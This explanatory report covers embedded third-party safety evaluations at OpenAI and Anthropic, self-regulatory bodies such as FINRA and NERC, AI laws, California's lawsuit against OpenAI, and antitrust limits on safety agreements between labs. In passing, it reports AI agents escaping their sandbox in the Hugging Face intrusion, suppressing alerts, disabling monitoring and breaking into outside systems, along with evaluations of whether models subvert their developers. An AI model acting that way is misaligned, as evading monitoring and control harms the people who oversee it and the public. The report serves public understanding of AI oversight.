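On 12 September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups would assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

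| Organisation | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Models' internal activity, studied on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
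| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, safety documents |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. It has also preliminarily agreed to a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organizations have not yet settled the scope.

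Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December and intends to return in early 2027 for about eight more. These visits are short compared with an employee's tenure, and a four-month assessment may end before the company has finished training and using the model in question.

Payment terms differ between the organisations. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it and its staff will take no money from OpenAI, which will supply only computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire is a less obvious choice for a public watchdog because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned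 it down, which suggests at least some independence.

Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with OpenAI employees the company has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

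### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This protection is hard to enforce because almost any damaging evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential. Apollo can, however, tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the agreement.

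Under a procedure called attestation, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a log showing the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited the assessment.

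Attestation protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misquotation. But interviews are one of the main advantages of working inside a company, and a company could refuse to confirm the most damaging statements. Formal conversations must also go on record, which prevents either side from changing its story later but may make employees less willing to talk.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because Apollo argues for embedded evaluation largely because of the danger from those models. Transluce will say which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

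If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. As at Peach Bottom, board members can act on criticism that executives have ignored if they are willing to overrule those executives, but the public still has to trust the committee.

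### Whether this is employee-level access

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". This describes the agreements fairly but falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Thezvi points out that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

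OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Thezvi takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the promise, though he welcomes the pilots and hopes they will lead to broader access. It is too early to say that OpenAI has broken the promise, because Altman made it only two months earlier and the company calls this a first phase. But the agreements do not commit OpenAI to employee-level access later.

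METR's scope is narrower than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The lack of incident analysis matters because California alleges, in a lawsuit filed in November, that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator with the incident records could have given the public an independent account of each one.

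On 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. According to his account in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

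Both descriptions of the access may be accurate, because the records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run are extensive but cover only one part of one model's training. The disagreement is over whether that is enough. For Apollo's four claims it is not, because records from one run can show what that run rewarded but not what other models have done during internal use. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how firm the limits are.

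### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to thezvi, the official reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw external auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

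The stated reason for the dismissals is too general to show whether they were justified. A company must be able to discipline someone who gives away secrets without permission, and former employees may have grievances of their own. But the case could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators, whatever its merits. Employees would have less to fear if the company stated in writing what they may tell an evaluator and promised not to punish them for it.

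### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

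Accenture's independence is in question because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic concedes that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund the work themselves. METR is also investigating Claude's hacking incidents.

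So far, Anthropic has promised broader access to Accenture, which has commercial ties to it, while OpenAI has given narrower access to organisations that are mostly more independent. Accenture could lose business by criticising Anthropic, so a critical report from it would be persuasive, but a favourable one would be less so.

### Leaked secrets and withheld evidence

CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its best model, and organisations such as METR assess several competitors. Every extra person with access also gives a hacker or spy another target.

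Employees create the same risks, however, and they too can leave for a competitor. Giving six more people access adds little risk at a company with thousands of staff. The company can reduce that risk further by screening evaluators, having them sign confidentiality agreements and requiring them to work on company devices, none of which narrows the investigation. Limiting which models evaluators can study also protects secrets, but it prevents them from finding problems in the excluded models.

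Redactions are easier to justify when the material would help someone steal a model or evade a monitor. The public can usually understand a finding without the source code, but needs to know that the company removed something and whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

### Terms that would let an outsider contradict a company

Suppose a company states that none of its models has tried to subvert its developers during internal use, and an evaluator finds a clear attempt by an unreleased model. Under the terms of the METR and Redwood pilot, the evaluator could publish at most a broad summary and could not independently disclose what the company had removed from it. Under Transluce's terms, the evaluator could not publish the result, although the board committee would see it. Apollo could say that the company's claim was false but might have to leave out the proof, so if the company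 denied it, readers would have to decide whom to believe.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. For an evaluator to contradict a company credibly in public, the contract would need at least these terms:

- The evaluator can search original logs, training records and incident reports for every model the claim covers, and the company does not choose the sample.
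- The evaluator can speak to any employee with relevant knowledge, and the company may not punish an employee for an honest answer.
- The evaluator can publish its conclusion without the company's approval, even about a model used only internally.
- The company can redact details only on grounds listed in advance, such as security or trade secrets. The report marks each redaction, and someone independent of both sides settles disputes.
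- The report lists every request for access that the company refused and explains which conclusions the refusal affected.
- The company cannot end the assessment early because it dislikes the findings.

The current pilots include parts of this list. Transluce will disclose refused requests, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its evidence. The largest gaps are the company's control over scope, the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models, and the lack of a referee from outside the company. Such a referee could read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the evaluator's conclusion, without revealing the evidence.

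## Penalties and the government behind an industry body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can put an American stockbroking firm out of business. Federal law requires almost all brokers to belong to it, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The electricity industry's reliability rules became binding under a similar arrangement after a blackout in 2003. AI companies have no such body overseeing them. They face a demanding law in Europe, milder ones in California and New York, and lawsuits under statutes that aren't specific to AI.

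### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members. Joining was voluntary, but the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for most firms in 1983. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

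FINRA writes its own rules but must file them with the SEC, which usually invites public comment before it approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require members and their staff to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can bar them from the industry if they refuse.

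Most FINRA disciplinary cases end in a settlement. The rest go to a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Members pay for FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. They elect seven of its governors, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. A firm that dislikes a decision can't take its fees elsewhere, because leaving FINRA means giving up most of its business. A voluntary AI body wouldn't have this protection, because a member could resign rather than pay a large fine.

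### Small fines and missed frauds

FINRA's fines came to about $174 million in 2016, $57 million in 2020 and nearly $90 million in 2023. It expelled 24 firms in 2016 and two in 2020. These totals can't show whether FINRA is strict enough, since fines could fall because brokers behave better or because examiners miss more. In 2021, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty and roughly 7% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

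Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises law firms in securities disputes, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory actions.

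FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted that FINRA's powers covered certificates from an offshore bank. Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a FINRA member, told customers their accounts held about $65 billion, but the money did not exist. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, though the committee thought examiners had missed reasons to ask more questions.

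The SEC had wider powers and did no better. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff, the first in 1992. A government backstop therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. The cases also show that a narrow remit is dangerous. An AI body with authority only over models on sale would have the same difficulty with models that companies used internally.

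Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more ordinary wrongdoing in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), using FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, which here includes settled customer complaints as well as regulators' findings. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more offenders.

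This is evidence that FINRA leaves many repeat offenders in the business, but not that a government agency would remove more of them. FINRA also deserves some credit for the study, because it publishes each adviser's record under the adviser's name. Nuclear inspectors at INPO keep even a plant's overall grade secret, so nobody outside the industry could do similar research on their work.

### The challenge from Alpine Securities

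A court case has raised doubts about how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, after finding that it had misused customers' assets and charged unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account open. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was using government power without enough government control.

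In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the expulsion. An expelled firm might go out of business before a later review could reverse the decision. The court let the rest of FINRA's case proceed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute.

The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's ordinary fines. But it suggests that an AI body with legal power to bar a company from the market would need a government agency to confirm its most severe penalties before they took effect. The delay would matter if the penalty were for a dangerous model. Congress could address this by letting the agency itself issue emergency orders.

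### How the electric grid's rules became binding

In 1968, American utilities set up a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary rules for keeping the grid running. In the late 1990s, growing competition in the wholesale power market gave utilities more reason to skip expensive precautions, much as AI companies have more reason to drop a promise that their rivals never made. NERC itself asked Congress to make the rules binding. Congress considered several bills but did not pass one.

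On 14 August 2003, a power line in Ohio touched a tree that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. A software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, and the operators did not understand what was happening as other lines failed. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinator had violated several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

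Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The law works in four steps:

- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power, certifies one organisation to write reliability standards. It chose NERC in 2006.
- NERC drafts a standard, and utilities and other interested groups vote on it. FERC can approve the result or send it back. It can't write the standard itself, but it can order NERC to address a particular problem.
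- NERC and its regional partners check compliance and can penalise any owner, operator or user of the main grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC.
- NERC reports each penalty to FERC, which has at least 30 days to step in before the penalty takes effect.

The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty, reportedly on Duke Energy, for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards.

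The United States has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, which is encouraging, but such events are too rare to prove that the law prevented one. The clearest test since then concerned a danger the binding rules did not cover. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas, and federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a more severe freeze again shut down many plants. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died. NERC and FERC then made cold-weather protection compulsory.

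Even under the 2005 law, the industry left an expensive precaution voluntary for ten years after a warning. FERC could have ordered a standard during that time but did not.

### Whether only the SEC can delegate

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an AI standards body under the SEC. Kahn explains the choice by saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

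The grid law contradicts this, since it expressly lets FERC certify NERC, approve its standards and review its penalties. Futures trading is another counterexample. In 1974 Congress allowed associations of futures firms to regulate their members under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the National Futures Association has done so since 1982. The CFTC approves the association's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and has delegated firm registration to it. Congress created a similar arrangement for horse racing in 2020, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

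The SEC has the longest experience of supervising such bodies, but its authority covers exchanges, brokers' associations and other securities organisations. Congress would have to pass a law to make a body's rules binding on everyone who trains a large AI model, and it could then choose a supervising agency with more expertise in computer security than in share trading.

### What a threat from government changes

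William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when brokers formed their association, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, explains why, using a model of an industry body that enforces rules against fraud.

In one model of self-regulation, customers hire agents who could cheat them, and an industry body decides how often to investigate and how severely to punish. Because the body acts in its members' interests, it investigates less often than customers would like. Weak enforcement raises the earnings of even honest agents, who otherwise compete with each other. A customer who knows that cheating is hard to detect has to pay an agent enough to make honesty worthwhile, and a rival can't win the business by asking for less because the customer wouldn't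 trust the cheaper offer.

DeMarzo and colleagues then allow the government in their model to run its own investigations. The industry body responds by investigating just often enough that the government doesn't.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what determines that level. Suppose customers want the body to investigate 20 cases in every 100, while its members would prefer five. Each case short of 20 costs customers $50 million a year. If stepping in costs the government $400 million a year, it will do so only when the shortfall is greater than eight, so the body investigates 12 cases. If the government already has skilled investigators and could step in for $100 million, the body has to investigate 18. If stepping in costs $1 billion, the government won't do it even when the body investigates only five cases, so the body investigates five.

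A government that relies on an industry body because it lacks expertise is therefore in a weak position to keep that body honest. It needs enough staff who understand frontier AI to take over some of the work, even if they seldom have to. The model deals with fraud against customers, who at least know that they are buying something. People whom an AI accident might harm have less influence than customers over the industry or the government, so the threat of government action could be weaker in practice than in the example.

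Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked how a regulator should use its threats in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed a ladder of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty
4. Criminal charges
5. Temporary suspension of a licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures only if the firm refuses to cooperate, and eases them when the firm improves. This saves effort and preserves the goodwill of firms that want to comply, while the harshest penalties give other firms a reason to cooperate. A regulator that has only a drastic penalty is weak, because firms know it will hesitate to close a business over a modest breach.

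American oversight of frontier AI has had a similar problem. The government can shut down a model, as it did with Fable 5, and officials can criticise a company in public, but they have few penalties in between for a company that tests its models carelessly. The ladder is also less suited to AI, because it works best when a firm commits a series of small breaches and the regulator can watch how it responds. Persuasion is a poor first step if the first serious breach could be a catastrophe, so a regulator would need to be able to start near the top.

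### When promises changed what firms did

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested whether enforcement makes voluntary promises more meaningful. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some plants had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a programme that reduced penalties for firms that found, disclosed and corrected them. Short and Toffel treated taking part as a promise to self-regulate and examined which plants then improved.

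Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

The finding about explicit threats seems to conflict with the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which a threat makes self-regulation stricter, but the two can be reconciled. Firms in a regularly inspected industry can expect someone to notice a broken promise, whereas a firm that is threatened individually may make a promise mainly to end the threat. Short and Toffel could not assign plants to the programme at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of plant that volunteered. Their results still give little support to the idea that voluntary promises can replace inspection.

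By that standard, the promises AI companies made to the White House and at the Seoul summit were unlikely to be kept, because no government routinely inspected the companies.

### The laws that bind AI developers

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law now in force for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test such models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and its source code, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

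The EU has also combined its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to help show that they comply with the act. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from industry and others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act. This arrangement is the closest that frontier AI has come to self-regulation backed by a government, although the companies do not run a joint body to enforce the code.

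The Commission's power depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. It is less clear how far that power extends to a model that a company is still training or uses only internally in another country.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report certain incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

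New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Strongest order it allows | Maximum penalty |
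|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| California SB 53 | No power to block a model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No power to block a model | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example of five companies, a company gained $100 million by skipping a safety measure. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every breach, though fines for several violations could add up and a company might fear the publicity more than the fine. The state laws are better suited to making companies disclose information than to stopping them from doing something profitable.

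In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the claim, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

The Hugging Face intrusion in July exposed a larger gap in California's AI law. OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test the company was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reports under the law also go to the state's emergency services office rather than to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but said the work was not finished.

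OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford the monitoring, but he also said the protections might be necessary. His concern about smaller competitors applies less to the current law, because its main duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

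### Suing a company over its own assurances

A company that makes a misleading safety promise to the public may break consumer-protection law. The FTC has used its general power over deceptive practices against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for the first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook agreed to such an order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

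Enforcing safety commitments through consumer law gives AI companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises little is harder to sue. A company's lawyer might suggest replacing "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing". Consumer law can punish a misleading safety framework, but it can't require a company to write a demanding one. SB 53 partly fills this gap by making a framework compulsory, though the company still chooses most of its contents.

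Several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and its suit also names Sam Altman. The state accuses the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, more than how OpenAI develops frontier models.

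### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns the development process itself and makes two claims.

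The first claim is that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the state cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

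The second claim is public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not depend on what a company promised, so if it succeeds, a developer with no published safety policy could still face a suit over dangerous tests.

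No court has yet ruled on either claim. OpenAI's spokesman told KPBS (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He is at least partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models broke into outside systems. But similar conduct by others is not usually a defense, and the state alleges particular failures at OpenAI. OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control to the state, but not all of them were cyberattacks.

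California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. In a case over surgical mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, because the courts counted some 240,000 misleading communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

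An injunction could matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents or isolate its tests properly, and punish it for disobeying. But the judge would have to set technical requirements without a specialist staff, and the case could take years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, ordered the Peach Bottom reactor to shut down within a week of learning in 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty.

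California has also had trouble finding out what happened. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. If a broker gave FINRA such an incomplete answer, FINRA could suspend it without filing a lawsuit.

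The suit may make companies more cautious about voluntary disclosure, because California built part of its case on what OpenAI had published about its own failures. A company that had investigated and disclosed less would have given the state less evidence. A law requiring every developer to report such incidents would reduce this disadvantage for more open companies, if officials could check for missing reports.

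An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. Four days earlier, however, Public Citizen and three other groups had filed a private suit seeking an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites a share filing in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

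## What competition law lets rival companies agree

A safety agreement between rival AI companies can break competition law if it limits what they produce, delays their products or shuts out a competitor. Under American law, companies are fairly free to share incident reports and write common tests, but much less free to agree on how capable their models may become. A good safety reason may not be a defence. The legally safest way for rivals to get such a limit is to ask the government to impose it.

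### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

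A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, does not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has made no agreement. Companies that do break it can have to pay private plaintiffs three times the harm they caused.

Four Supreme Court cases show how the law treats bodies that make rules for their own industries:

- *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange ordered its members to cut their direct wire links to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, and refused to tell him why. The court held that the exchange's duty to police its members did not excuse this, because it had given Silver no explanation and no chance to reply.
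- *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred engineers from discussing fees until a customer had chosen one of them, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial.
- *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the committee's chairman engineered an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it against the rival. The court held the society liable, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.
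- *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new voters to keep plastic conduit out of its widely adopted code. They won by four votes. The court held that the legal protection for lobbying a government did not cover rigging a private vote.

The engineers' case is the most difficult precedent for AI companies. The engineers lost even though a collapsing bridge would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. This weakens Felstead's suggestion that a court might be more lenient with AI companies because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't their customers.

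Competition law can permit an otherwise illegal agreement between rivals if a public agency supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange's members fix their commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and actively reviewed them. No agency has similar authority over agreements between AI companies.

### Protection for standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires American courts to judge the standards work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. It also limits a body's liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if the body notifies the government in time. To qualify, the body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, hear objections, allow appeals and work by consensus. A body whose founders wrote the standards by themselves might not qualify. The law doesn't protect the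 companies that take part, so they could still owe triple damages.

An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, treats joint research ventures similarly. AI companies could use it to pool their research on monitoring models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls its protection partial. The law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' separate research, as an agreement to slow down would.

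The European Union's treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A binding AI safety standard would not meet all these conditions, because companies would have to comply with it. It could still be lawful, but the Commission would have to examine its effects. The companies could also claim an exemption by showing that the benefits outweighed the harm, that consumers received a fair share of the benefits, that the restriction was indispensable, and that real competition remained.

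The EU has already punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that made a similar agreement would say that it made their products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made theirs worse for the public. That might help the AI companies win an exemption, but they would have to prove the safety benefit.

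### Four agreements in order of risk

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | Including prices, costs or plans for future models |
| Write common tests | Low to moderate | Designing the tests around the founders' own models |
| Refuse to release a model that fails a test | Moderate to high | Making one company's failure stop another company's work |
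| Limit training jointly | High | Making the limit binding and punishing breaches |

Sharing incident reports has the clearest precedent. In 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC, which together enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. A report on how a model escaped from a test would fit this description, but not if it also revealed when the company planned to sell the model.

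Common tests are riskier because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes, as aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel*. Companies abused this kind of influence in both the boiler and conduit cases.

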